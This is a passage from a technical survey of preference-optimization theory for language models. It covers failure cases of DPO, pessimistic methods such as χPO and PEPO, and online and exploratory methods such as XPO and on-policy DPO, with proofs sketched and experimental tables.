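This error doesn't change the DPO loss. A is still 2.7 times as likely as B, as under π*, so both policies make the same prediction for every comparison in the data. If the implicit rewards were too low by 0.5 instead of 0.1, more than 99% of the probability would go to C, again without changing the loss. In Fisch and colleagues' example, a policy nearly always gave an unseen response because a single label pushed a reward difference towards infinity. Here the error can occur even if the labels are noisy and unlimited in number, and all reward differences between compared responses are correct.

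Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO, whose squared loss also fixes only the ratio between A and B. They conjecture that the result extends to other methods that learn by contrasting fixed pairs of responses.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee question whether DPO can actually output such a policy (*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, 2025). The policy minimizes the DPO loss with unlimited data, so the loss alone doesn't exclude it. But training starts from the reference model, so C can gain probability only through weights that the network shares between responses. Experiments by Razin and colleagues on refusals show that probability can move to unwanted responses, but we can't predict from the counterexample when this will happen. Gopalan and colleagues also show that good coverage isn't enough, since DPO can fail even with a uniform reference model if the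 network can't express the right policy.

Another weakness of the counterexample is that language models rarely, if ever, assign a response a probability of exactly zero. Huang and colleagues define the DPO objective to exclude policies that give responses the reference model never gives, which rules out the counterexample. A different construction by Song and colleagues still works under this definition. Suppose the reference model gives some response once in 10,000 samples, and DPO's implicit reward for it is 10 points too high compared with the others. Because the response is so rare, the average squared error is again 0.01. But with β = 0.1, the error multiplies the odds of that response by e^100, and the policy gives almost no other response.

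C_glo is at least 10,000 in this second example, so the DPO bound correctly implies that an average error of 0.01 is too large. A big enough dataset would contain the rare response and reveal the mistake. Global coverage is therefore "necessary" only in the sense that, if C_glo is infinite, accuracy on the data does not guarantee that DPO will perform well. When C_glo is large but finite, DPO needs more accurate rewards, though it may perform much better than the bound.

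### How much depends on bounded rewards

A reward model could fail in the first counterexample too. If it gave C an extremely high score, and the reference model gave C even a tiny probability, the second stage would move nearly all probability to C. Song and colleagues acknowledge this kind of failure and exclude it by assuming bounded scores, on the grounds that developers routinely clip or normalize rewards during reinforcement learning. DPO's implicit reward, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), has no such limit, a distinction Zhao and colleagues also make.

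So the separation depends on the assumptions about the two classes of rewards, as well as on the two training methods. If DPO's implicit rewards also differed by at most 2R' across all responses to a prompt, its policy would satisfy the same KL limit. This bound is harder to enforce for DPO because its loss can influence responses outside the dataset only indirectly, whereas a developer can clip a reward model's score for any response the policy generates.

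Even with bounded rewards, C_KL can be extremely large. With R' = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20. Suppose the reference model's least likely response has a probability of 10^−200, so that C_glo is 10^200. A policy that gives this response 4% of the time and otherwise follows the reference model has a KL divergence of about 18, which is within the limit. C_KL is therefore at least 4 × 10^198, at most 25 times smaller than C_glo.

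Two-stage RLHF can't produce every policy in the KL ball, so the formula for π̂ gives a tighter limit. If scores lie between −R' and R', the ratio π̂/π_ref stays below exp(2R'/β), whatever the length of the response. With the same R' and β, this limit is e^20, or about 4.9 × 10^8. Huang and colleagues give the equivalent limit for rewards between 0 and a maximum.

A ratio of that size still allows serious mistakes. Suppose every response has a true reward of −1, but the reward model gives +1 to one response that the reference model produces once in 100 million samples. The average squared error is only 4 × 10^−8, yet the optimal policy for this reward model produces the overrated response 83% of the time. Bounded rewards keep the loss in J finite, but they don't prevent the policy from favoring responses that the reward model scores incorrectly.

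Single-policy coverage is perfect in this example, because all true rewards are equal and so π* is the reference model. The example illustrates a conjecture by Song and colleagues that single-policy coverage isn't enough for two-stage RLHF, because a KL penalty still allows exponentially large ratios. They left a proof to future work.

### HyPO: adding a KL penalty on the policy's own responses

The analysis suggests a repair for DPO. One could first discard every policy whose KL divergence from the reference model exceeds 2R'/β, then minimize the DPO loss over the rest. Song and colleagues prove that this would give DPO the same kind of guarantee as two-stage RLHF, with C_KL in place of C_glo. Since nobody can check every policy in advance, their practical method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), adds a penalty instead. It minimizes

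DPO loss + λ·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where λ is a weight that the developer has to tune, because R' is unknown.

Each HyPO training step first computes the DPO loss on a batch of recorded comparisons. The current policy then generates new responses, and the update makes a response less likely if its log-ratio log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is high. In the experiments, the policy generated two responses to each prompt, and each one's log-ratio served as the baseline for the other. If the policy starts to give a response that the reference model almost never gives, as with C in the counterexample, this penalty can make that response less likely again. HyPO needs no labels for the new responses, and no reward model or critic.

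Song and colleagues tested HyPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, using Pythia models of two sizes. They report averages over three runs.

| Model size | Method | GPT-4 win rate | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

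HyPO greatly reduces KL at both sizes, as expected from a method that penalizes it directly. The evidence for better summaries is stronger for the larger model. For the smaller one, the gain of 4.3 percentage points from three runs is only suggestive, because the standard deviation between runs was about 2.5 points for each method. When the larger model was trained for five passes over the data instead of one, HyPO also stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did.

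For general chat, they trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test of how well models follow instructions, the win rate adjusted for response length was 26.0% for the original model, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, which rates two-turn conversations on a 10-point scale, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. All three models averaged about 65% on five tests of knowledge and reasoning.

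The chat results are weaker evidence for the theory than the summarization results. HyPO's penalty in the chat runs also included a length term, which DPO lacked, so the gains may not come from the KL term alone. The responses in UltraFeedback also came from other models, whereas the theorems assume they come from the reference model.

HyPO keeps DPO's memory advantage but is much slower than DPO, because the policy has to generate text during training. One pass over the chat data took HyPO 18 hours and DPO 3 on the same eight GPUs. On summaries, HyPO took 4 to 5 hours and DPO 1 to 2.

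HyPO's win rate on summaries also remained below published results for PPO. Song and colleagues conclude that their theory may not explain every advantage of online RLHF, and suggest that a separately learned reward model may generalize better to new responses.

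## Can an offline method cope with poor coverage?

When a dataset covers only some responses well, a method can still find a policy that chooses well among them, as long as it doesn't rely on high scores based on little data. This caution is called pessimism. A pessimistic method rates each response or policy by the lowest reward that is plausible given the data. The aim is to guarantee, with only single-policy coverage, that the learned policy is nearly as good as any policy the data cover well.

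### An accurate reward and a bad choice

Zhu and colleagues showed that a reward model can be accurate on the data and still lead to a bad policy. They studied linear rewards and a greedy policy, which always picks the response with the highest fitted reward. In some problems, the greedy policy for the maximum-likelihood reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward for any number of comparisons n > 1. Under the same coverage assumption, a pessimistic version loses only on the order of √(d/n), where d is the number of features.

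For example, suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the developer knows that no reward differs from B's by more than 2. The dataset contains 9,999 comparisons of A with B and one of C with B. C has a 27% chance of winning its one comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood gives it the highest permitted score, 2, and the greedy policy chooses C, which is 2 points worse than A. But C's error of 3 points adds only 9/10,000 = 0.0009 to the average squared error on the data. More comparisons of A with B would reduce the average error further without changing the policy's choice.

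A pessimistic policy uses the lower end of a confidence interval instead. A's estimated lead over B, minus three standard errors, is about 0.93. C's single win would still have a 12% chance if C were 2 points worse than B, so C's low estimate is −2. The policy therefore chooses A.

The failure occurs only if C remains rare as the dataset grows. Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, hold each pair's share of the comparisons fixed. Their method estimates reward differences from observed win rates and picks the response with the highest estimate. It uses no pessimism, yet its expected loss falls exponentially in n. They also prove that no method can reliably find the best response if the comparisons leave some of the necessary reward differences undetermined. Pessimism therefore matters most when some responses appear in a very small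 share of the comparisons. This is normal for language models, because most possible responses never occur in the data.

### General reward functions

Zhu and colleagues' confidence intervals depend on linear rewards. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to any class of reward functions, including neural networks. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, first fits a reward by maximum likelihood. It then keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a set margin of the best one, and chooses the policy that solves

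max over π, min over the remaining r, of E_π[r] − E_ref[r].

The method evaluates each policy using the plausible reward function least favourable to it. It must subtract the average reward of a reference distribution because comparisons determine only reward differences. Zhan and colleagues prove that the resulting policy performs at least nearly as well as any policy the data cover, even if the data cover other policies poorly.

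The difficulty is computational. Evaluating a single policy requires finding the network weights that make it look worst, among all those that fit the data almost as well as the best ones. These worst weights change whenever the policy does. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that this step is hard in general, and suggest a practical version that replaces the strict limit on the likelihood with a penalty.

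### Why a KL penalty is too weak

Zhu and colleagues suggested that the regularization used to train InstructGPT could itself supply pessimism. Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak for this. Let e be the error in a learned reward difference. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

E_π|e| = E_ref[(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))·|e|] ≤ √(C_π·E_ref[e²]),

where C_π is the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses from π. This average ratio limits how much larger the error can be under the policy than on the data. It equals 1 + 2D_χ², where D_χ² is the χ² divergence (chi-squared divergence),

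D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½·E_ref[(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1)²].

KL can stay small even when some ratios are huge. Suppose a policy follows the reference model except that it gives one response 10% of the time, while the reference model gives it once in a million samples. The KL divergence is only 1.06, but C_π is about 10,000, so the error can be up to 100 times larger under the policy than on the data. With β = 0.1, a KL penalty subtracts 0.11 points from this policy's reward, while a χ² penalty subtracts 500.

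### χPO: one extra term in the DPO loss

Huang and colleagues' method, χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), uses both penalties. It aims to maximize

E_π[r(x,y)] − β·D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The derivation follows DPO's. Fix a prompt and write z for the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The mixed divergence is the average under the reference model of f(z) = ½(z − 1)² + z log z. Maximizing the objective while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1 gives, for every response, the condition

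r(x,y) = β·f′(z) + c(x) = β(z + log z) + c(x),

where c(x) depends only on the prompt. It cancels in the difference between two rewards, just as β log Z(x) does in DPO. With φ(z) = z + log z, the loss for a comparison is

−log σ( β·φ(z_w) − β·φ(z_l) ),

where z_w and z_l are the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses. DPO has log z in place of φ(z), so the two losses differ by one term. χPO also clips the reward difference inside σ to between −2R and 2R, where R is the range of the true rewards.

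The KL term keeps the derivation valid. With a χ² penalty alone, the best policy may give some responses zero probability, and the condition above fails for them. Because log z goes to −∞ as z approaches zero, even a small KL term keeps every probability positive.

χPO limits the ratio z = π/π_ref for every response. The probabilities under π and π_ref both sum to 1, so at least one response has z ≤ 1, and hence φ(z) ≤ 1. Rewards differ by at most R, so φ(z) is at most 1 + R/β for every other response. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, no ratio can exceed 11, and solving z + log z = 11 gives a tighter limit of about 8.8. Under a KL penalty alone, the limit is e^(R/β), or about 22,000. In the earlier example, the reference model gave a response once in 100 million samples, but an overestimated reward led two-stage RLHF to give it 83% of the time. Under χPO's penalty, the policy would give it at most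 21 times in 100 million.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with four responses and two candidate reward functions, which are identical except that the rewards of responses B and C are swapped. The next table shows their example with 10,000 comparisons and β = 0.05. The reference model produces B and C so rarely that both are missing from the dataset about 14% of the time. When both are missing, the two reward functions fit the data equally well, and the table shows the case where training settles on the wrong one.

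| Response | π_ref | True reward | Fitted reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 31% | 99.9% |
| B | 0.005% | 1 | 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| C | 0.005% | 0 | 1 | 69% | 0.05% |
| D | 49.99% | 0 | 0 | about 0 | 0.03% |

DPO's average true reward is 0.16, worse than the reference model's 0.25, while χPO's is 0.50. Neither method can find B without data about it, but χPO finds A, the better of the two responses in the data, and raises its probability, whereas DPO lowers it.

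### The single-policy guarantee

The proof uses the fact that χPO's policy π̂ is the best policy for its own implicit reward under the mixed penalty. Ignoring constant factors, the implicit reward can overestimate π̂ by up to ε√C_π̂, where ε is the root-mean-square error in reward differences on responses from the reference model. The penalty subtracts β·C_π̂, which leaves an overestimate of at most ε²/(4β), so the bound does not depend on how well the trained policy is covered. This step fails for a KL penalty because that penalty grows only with the logarithm of the ratio.

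What remains is

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ ε√C* + β·C* + ε²/β,

where J is now the average true reward without a penalty, and C* is the average ratio for π*. A large β makes the second term large because the policy stays too close to the reference model, while a small β makes the third term large because the policy exploits errors. Choosing β = ε/√C* balances them. Substituting the statistical error for ε gives a loss on the order of

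e^(2R)·√(C*·log|Π| / n),

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The best β depends on C*, which a developer doesn't know. A choice that works without this knowledge replaces √C* with C*.

The guarantee also assumes that the compared responses come from the reference model, that the policies' implicit rewards are bounded, and that the network can express the optimal policy for the mixed penalty.

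Huang and colleagues tested χPO on TL;DR with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The figures are win rates with standard errors over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
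| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

χPO is far more robust to long training and a small β. But at the standard setting in the first row, which is also the best one for both methods, the difference is well within the noise. Comparing the methods at the same β also favours χPO when β is too small, because χPO applies a second penalty on top of DPO's. The experiment therefore supports χPO as protection against badly chosen settings more than as a way to improve a well-tuned model.

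### Adding a supervised term to DPO

Three papers from 2024, led by Zhihan Liu, Shicong Cen and Adam Fisch, proposed a different remedy, which minimizes

DPO loss − αβ·E[log π(y|x)],

where the average runs over responses from the reference model and α is a weight. The second term is an ordinary supervised loss. It directly discourages the policy from moving its probability to responses that the reference model rarely gives.

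The term comes from a problem much like Zhan and colleagues'. An adversary chooses a reward r that makes the policy look bad but pays for a poor fit to the comparisons:

max over π, min over r, of α(E_π[r] − E_ref[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)) + reward-model loss of r.

If one can swap the maximum and the minimum, the inner problem becomes the standard problem of finding the best policy for a given reward. Its solution is π_r = π_ref·exp(r/β)/Z, and its value is β log Z − E_ref[r]. Since β log π_r = β log π_ref + r − β log Z, that value equals the supervised term, −β·E_ref[log π_r], plus a constant.

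Liu et al. proved a single-policy guarantee for the original problem, and it carries over to the simple loss if the swap is valid. According to Barla et al., the bound from Cen et al. still contains a term for coverage of all policies.

The swap is valid if the class of rewards is convex, meaning that the average of any two allowed reward functions is also allowed. Linear rewards satisfy this, but networks of a fixed size generally don't, because one network usually can't reproduce the average output of two others. The four-response example from Huang and colleagues shows what can go wrong without convexity. When B and C are missing from the data, the two reward functions have the same DPO loss. They also have the same supervised loss, because the reference model gives B and C equal probability, so minimizing the combined loss doesn't favor the right one. If the average of the two were allowed,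 it would have a lower supervised loss, and the resulting policy would almost always answer A.

In this example, DPO could avoid most of the damage with a larger β. At β = 0.11 it would lose only about 0.01 compared with always answering A. Huang and colleagues therefore add a second prompt on which a large β performs badly, and prove that with the supervised term, no choice of α and β guarantees that the loss falls quickly as the number of comparisons, n, grows. With a probability of at least 6%, the loss against a policy whose ratios never exceed 2 is at least 1/16 if β is small and at least log 2/(16 log n) if β is large. The second bound falls only from 0.005 at 10,000 comparisons to 0.0016 at a trillion, while χPO's bound shrinks like 1/√n.

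The counterexample uses two reward functions, makes B and C rarer as n grows, and breaks ties in the worst way. It disproves a general guarantee for the supervised term but doesn't show that the term fails for real networks.

### When the data come from other models

χPO measures uncertainty by the reference model's probabilities, which is a mistake if other models wrote the compared responses. Barla and colleagues' method, Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO), measures it by disagreement instead. PEPO splits the dataset into L parts and trains a slightly more cautious version of DPO on each. The final policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest one it has under any of the L policies, after a correction that puts them on a common scale. Leaving out that correction, suppose two policies give A, B and C probabilities of (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.5,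 0.4, 0.1). The minima are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, so the final policy gives A 71% of the time and B and C 14% each.

A test with three responses shows how χPO can fail. The responses have average rewards of 1, 1.5 and 1, and the second, which is the best, makes up 93% of the responses in the data. If the reference model gives the responses with the same probabilities as the data source, χPO and PEPO both outperform DPO. Barla and colleagues then used a reference model that gives the third response 99.95% of the time and each of the others 0.025%. χPO treats the best response as uncertain because the reference model rarely gives it, even though it is the most common response in the data. With their setting of β = 0.001, χPO would give the best response only about 12% of the time even if it learned the average rewards exactly. PEPO finds the best response once the dataset is large enough.

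Barla and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for PEPO that requires no knowledge of the data source. But the proof treats every prompt and response separately, and the number of comparisons it requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses. For a language model, that number is too large for the bound to be useful. The theorem also requires about 3.5·log(|X||A|²/δ) policies, where |X| and |A| are the numbers of prompts and responses and δ is the permitted chance of failure. That is 51 policies for 1,000 prompts with 10 responses each and δ = 0.05, whereas two or three worked best in the experiments with language models. It is not yet known whether a DPO-like method can achieve such a guarantee for general networks without knowledge of the data source.

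PEPO nevertheless did well in experiments. After training on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model beat its starting version on AlpacaEval 2 in 76.1% of cases with PEPO, 70.7% with χPO and 69.7% with DPO plus a supervised term. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Each figure is from the method's best epoch. The PEPO runs combined the policies token by token, which only approximates the rule in the theorem. The exact rule is slower because it requires drawing whole responses and rejecting many of them. PEPO also has to run several policies to generate text, and it doesn't produce a single network that a developer could train further.

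In *LatentCP-DPO*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimate uncertainty with conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to build sets of outcomes with a guaranteed chance of containing the true one. They first train a DPO policy on some of the labelled comparisons. They then measure how improbable the labels on other comparisons are under this policy, and use the results to decide which outcomes are plausible for a new pair. The final policy is trained on unlabelled pairs, always against the least favourable plausible reward.

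For a single pair, this gives a finite target, so the method, like IPO, never pushes a gap towards infinity. If only a win for A is plausible, the ideal policy predicts that A wins with probability 1 − γ/α, where the developer chooses the error rates α and γ, with γ below α/2. With α = 0.2 and γ = 0.02, the target is 90%. If both outcomes are plausible, the target is 50%.

The upper bound on its loss has separate terms for the network's limits, the conformal uncertainty and the number of unlabelled pairs. All of them are multiplied by a coverage coefficient that takes the worst case over every candidate policy, so this isn't a single-policy guarantee. A lower bound shows what the caution can cost. In some problems, with a probability of at least 1/16 once the first policy has turned out a certain way, the loss is at least a constant times

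d/n_opt + (1 − 2γ/α)²·(γ + 1/n_cal),

where d measures the complexity of the policy class, and n_opt and n_cal are the numbers of unlabelled pairs and held-out labels. Adding unlabelled pairs removes the first term but not the second. In tests with Qwen3-8B on rankings of six responses, the method's sets of plausible rankings were 2.8% smaller than DPO's, and its accuracy on pairs was 66.6% against 66.5%. These are very small gains for a much more complicated procedure.

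### Where the guarantees run out

χPO's bound contains a factor of e^(2R), which also results from the flatness of the logistic curve. This factor is 7.4 for R = 1 but about 22,000 for R = 5. The number of comparisons needed for a given loss grows with the square of the factor, which is about 490 million for R = 5. Huang and colleagues regard exponential dependence on R as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model, and Barla and colleagues cite a conjecture that it is unavoidable offline. A smaller exponent may still be possible. In PEPO's bound, the number of comparisons grows only as e^R, or 148 for R = 5, although the dependence on the number of responses is much worse.

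Without the Bradley-Terry model, the goal is a policy that no other policy beats, as in Nash learning. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage isn't enough to find one. They construct two sets of preferences, each with an unbeaten policy whose ratios are at most 2. Every method stays a fixed distance from the goal on at least one of the two sets, however many comparisons it has.

A simpler example shows why. Suppose the data contain only responses A and B, each preferred half the time, and consider two possibilities for a third response, C.

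| Comparison | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 50% | 50% |
| A against C | 75% | 0% |
| B against C | 0% | 75% |

No policy beats always answering A in the first case, or always answering B in the second. The data cover both policies well, but look identical in the two cases. A policy that mostly answers A or B risks losing to C, while one that often answers C risks losing to A or B. However a policy mixes the three answers, some opponent beats it at least 58% of the time in one of the two cases.

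With a single reward, not knowing how good C is would do no harm, because a pessimistic method could answer A and do as well as any policy that the data cover. Here, whether A is a good answer depends on how it fares against C. Huang and colleagues show that a self-play version of χPO can still succeed under a stronger condition, which is that for every policy, the data cover some opponent that does almost as well against it as the best opponent does.

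## Does labelling the model's own fresh responses help?

An offline method can't learn how good a response is if nobody has compared it or anything like it. A developer can avoid this limit by sampling new responses during training and having people compare them. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* calls a method online only if it obtains new labels in this way. By that definition, PPO with a fixed reward model is offline. The policy generates new responses during training, but a model fitted to the old comparisons scores them, so the scores add no new information about what people prefer.

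Most experiments on online methods also use a reward model, because human labels are expensive. But here the reward model replaces the annotators, and the researchers treat its judgements as the true preferences.

### The loop of sampling, labelling and updating

In each round of online training, the developer fits a policy to all the comparisons collected so far, samples two responses to each prompt in a batch, has annotators choose between them, and adds their choices to the dataset. Meta started Llama 2 with 1.5 million public comparisons and collected about 1.4 million more. Meta and Anthropic typically ran a round every week.

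*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* proves guarantees for three versions of this process, assuming that the reward is linear in d known features. The offline version uses pessimism and collects no new labels. The policy it learns falls short of any comparison policy by at most an amount proportional to the uncertainty that remains, given the data, about the difference in reward between the comparison policy and a reference policy.

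The hybrid version starts with a dataset and then repeatedly compares a response from the current best policy with one from the reference policy. The bound has a similar form, but the new comparisons also reduce the uncertainty. They should reduce it a lot, since they increasingly come from policies close to π*. However, the explicit rate in the paper does not account for the new data's coverage, so this benefit is plausible but not part of the theorem.

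The fully online version needs no initial coverage. After about d log d rounds, at least one of its policies is within ε of the optimum. It needs on the order of d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons in total, where γ is small if rewards can be large enough to reach the flat part of σ. This guarantee requires the second response to come from the most informative policy, one whose reward relative to the first policy is very uncertain. Nobody has a formula for this uncertainty in a neural network, so developers use substitutes. Anthropic compared responses from models saved at different training steps, and Meta also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are.

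### Why ordinary sampling can miss good responses

The simplest form of online DPO draws both responses from the current policy. Suppose a prompt has two responses, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0, and the reference model gives A once in a million samples. With β = 0.05, the optimal policy gives A 99.8% of the time. But the first 10,000 comparisons have only a 2% chance of including A. When both responses are B, the DPO loss is log 2 for every policy, so the gradient is zero and the policy stays at the reference model.

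Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this passive exploration and prove that it can fail for a long time. For any β below about 0.087, they construct a problem with two responses in which online DPO has a fixed chance of staying at least 1/8 below the optimum for ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds, or about 134,000 rounds when β = 0.01. The bound is loose for larger β. At β = 0.05 it gives only six rounds, while the example above would typically take hundreds of thousands.

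Their method, XPO, draws one response from the current policy and another, ỹ, from the reference model. After each round it minimizes

DPO loss + α·Σ log π(ỹ|x),

where both terms are sums over all comparisons so far and α is a positive weight. The second term is the supervised term of the pessimistic methods with its sign reversed. It lowers the probability of the reference model's responses as far as the comparisons allow. In the example, it makes B less likely and A more likely, so A soon appears in a comparison. If A wins, the policy has found a better response, and if A loses, the new label corrects the policy.

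This is a form of optimism, which means acting on the most favourable view the data still permit. The supervised term came from assuming an adversary who chooses a reward that makes the policy look bad compared with the reference model. Reversing the sign makes training favour rewards under which the best policy does much better than the reference model's responses.

Xie and colleagues prove that, after T rounds, the best policy found so far satisfies, up to logarithmic factors,

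J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ (V + R)·e^(2R)·√(C_cov·log|Π| / T).

Here R is the range of the rewards, V limits the size of the implicit rewards, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The theorem assumes that the comparisons follow Bradley-Terry, that the network can express π*, and that V is finite. The coverability, C_cov, is the smallest coverage constant that any single data source could achieve for all candidate policies. In the example it is at most 2, because a source that gives A and B equally often gives each at least half as often as any policy does. The reference model's coverage is far worse, because π* gives A almost a million times as often as the reference model does.

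C_cov can still be enormous for long responses. If the candidate policies included, for every possible response, one that always gives that response, C_cov would equal the number of possible responses. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the candidate policies are much more restricted. The XPO loss is also non-convex, even for simple policies, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to minimize as β gets smaller.

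An eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with three rounds of XPO, using labels from a preference model, scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2% on Arena-Hard, another automatic chat test. With three rounds of DPO instead, it scored 27.3% and 24.9%. Repeated runs can differ by 3 to 4 points, so these results don't establish that XPO's optimism term helps.

### How each batch improves the next

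Even without deliberate exploration, fresh sampling can be very efficient once good responses start to appear. Kim and colleagues prove this for a simple version of on-policy DPO. In each round, the current policy generates n pairs of responses, annotators label them, and DPO fits a new policy to that batch alone, keeping the original reference model. All the policies, including π*, have the form π_ref·exp(θ·φ)/Z, where φ is a list of known features and θ is a list of weights.

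Let D_k be the distance between the weights after k rounds and those of π*, and let C(D) be the worst coverage of π* by any policy within distance D. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the next error satisfies

D_(k+1)² ≤ C(D_k)/n.

C(D) is 1 when the distance is zero and can grow as fast as e^(2D). A policy closer to π* therefore generates more informative comparisons, which bring the next policy even closer. The table shows this calculation for a starting distance of 4, batches of 3,000 comparisons and C(D) = e^(2D).

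| Round | Distance of the sampling policy | Coverage | Distance after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2,981 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 7.3 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 1.1 | 0.019 |

If all 9,000 comparisons came from the reference model, the same formula would give a distance of 0.58, and reaching 0.019 would take about eight million comparisons. But the batches must be large enough from the start. With only 100 comparisons, the bound after the first round is 5.5, which is larger than the starting distance.

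Kim and colleagues show that with a fixed dataset, reaching a distance of ε can take on the order of C/ε² comparisons, where C is the initial coverage. On-policy DPO needs roughly the larger of D₀²/ε² and C·log(D₀/ε), where D₀ is the largest possible starting distance. Fresh sampling thus reduces the number of comparisons needed for high precision, but the first batch still needs about C comparisons. The proof also assumes bounded rewards, Bradley-Terry labels and a network that can express π*.

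Kim and colleagues remove the dependence on C by drawing half of each batch from a fixed distribution, chosen in advance so that no response's reward remains very uncertain. Two rounds of about d·D₀²/ε² comparisons each are then enough. But finding this distribution requires known features and a separate calculation for every prompt, which would be difficult for a language model.

### Experiments with fresh responses

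The practical advantage of online training was clear before this theory existed. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports controlled experiments at Google DeepMind in which online methods clearly did better. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data alone could explain the gap. Policies trained offline were better at identifying the preferred response in a pair, but worse at generating responses, than policies trained online. Kim and colleagues list work by Tajwar and colleagues from the same year among the studies that found an advantage for on-policy methods, and also cite it for the risk that offline data reinforce bad behaviour in the model that generated them.

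The theory of Kim and colleagues doesn't fully explain what Tang and colleagues observed. In the theory, each new policy depends only on the latest batch, so an offline learner given the final batch would learn the same policy. Coverage would then account for the whole gap between online and offline training. If it doesn't for real networks, part of the cause must be something the theory leaves out, such as the path gradient descent takes.

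Kim and colleagues confirmed the advantage in their own experiments in 2026. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, with labels from a larger reward model. On-policy DPO improved over five rounds, whereas offline DPO, trained for five passes over the first round's data, stopped improving early and got worse after the first pass. In a chat experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and then 45.4% over three on-policy rounds, while three passes of offline DPO reached 41.3%.

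The summarization experiment kept the amount of training equal, but on-policy DPO used five times as many labels because it obtained a new one for every prompt in each round. The result is good evidence that new labels are better than repeated training on old ones, but weaker evidence that a label on the current policy's responses is more useful than a label on the reference model's.

### Samplers that speed up learning

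A developer can also choose pairs that make gradient descent faster. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024) starts from the DPO gradient, which for a pair with true reward difference t and implicit reward difference t̂ is proportional to σ(t) − σ(t̂). The error that training has to remove is t − t̂. When this error is small, the gradient is roughly proportional to σ′(t)·(t − t̂), where σ′ is the slope of σ. The error therefore shrinks slowly for pairs with a large reward difference, because σ′(t) is nearly zero.

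Drawing each pair with a probability proportional to 1/σ′(t) cancels the slope. This works out neatly, since

1/σ′(t) = 2 + e^t + e^(−t).

The 2 corresponds to drawing both responses uniformly. The other two terms correspond to drawing one response with probability proportional to e^r and the other with probability proportional to e^(−r), which pairs a response that is probably good with one that is probably bad. Since the true reward is unknown, the practical version of the sampler uses the implicit reward instead.

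Shi and colleagues prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1, uniform sampling reduces the error in every reward difference to at most 0.588^T after T steps. The mixed sampler reduces it to at most 0.611^(2^T − 1). After five steps, the bound is 0.07 for uniform sampling and 0.0000002 for the mixed sampler. The proof requires a separate parameter for each response and exact gradients, as if every win rate were known. With noisy gradients, the theorem guarantees only that the mixed sampler quickly reduces the error to a small multiple of the noise.

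Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, derive a similar sampler from a different goal, which is to make the DPO gradient point in the direction that increases J fastest. Some of their pairs come from the current policy π. In the others, one response comes from each of

π⁺ ∝ π^(1+β)·π_ref^(−β) and π⁻ ∝ π^(1−β)·π_ref^β.

The first policy goes further in the direction training has already taken, and the second goes part of the way back to the reference model. Feng and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights on the prompts, the gradient of the DPO loss is then proportional to that of −J, apart from a second-order error. In experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, a simplified version reduced annotation and computation by more than 40% when new pairs were collected after each pass. The same reward model provided the labels and measured the result, so the reduction might be smaller with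 human annotators.

The language-model experiments by Shi and colleagues help separate the effect of fresh responses from the effect of the sampler. Each method ran for three rounds with the same computation budget. The table shows win rates against the reference model on test prompts, as judged by the reward model that supplied the labels.

| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
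|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference model | 73.3% ± 0.5 | 79.0% ± 0.9 |
| Both from the current policy | 78.3% ± 0.2 | 83.5% ± 0.9 |
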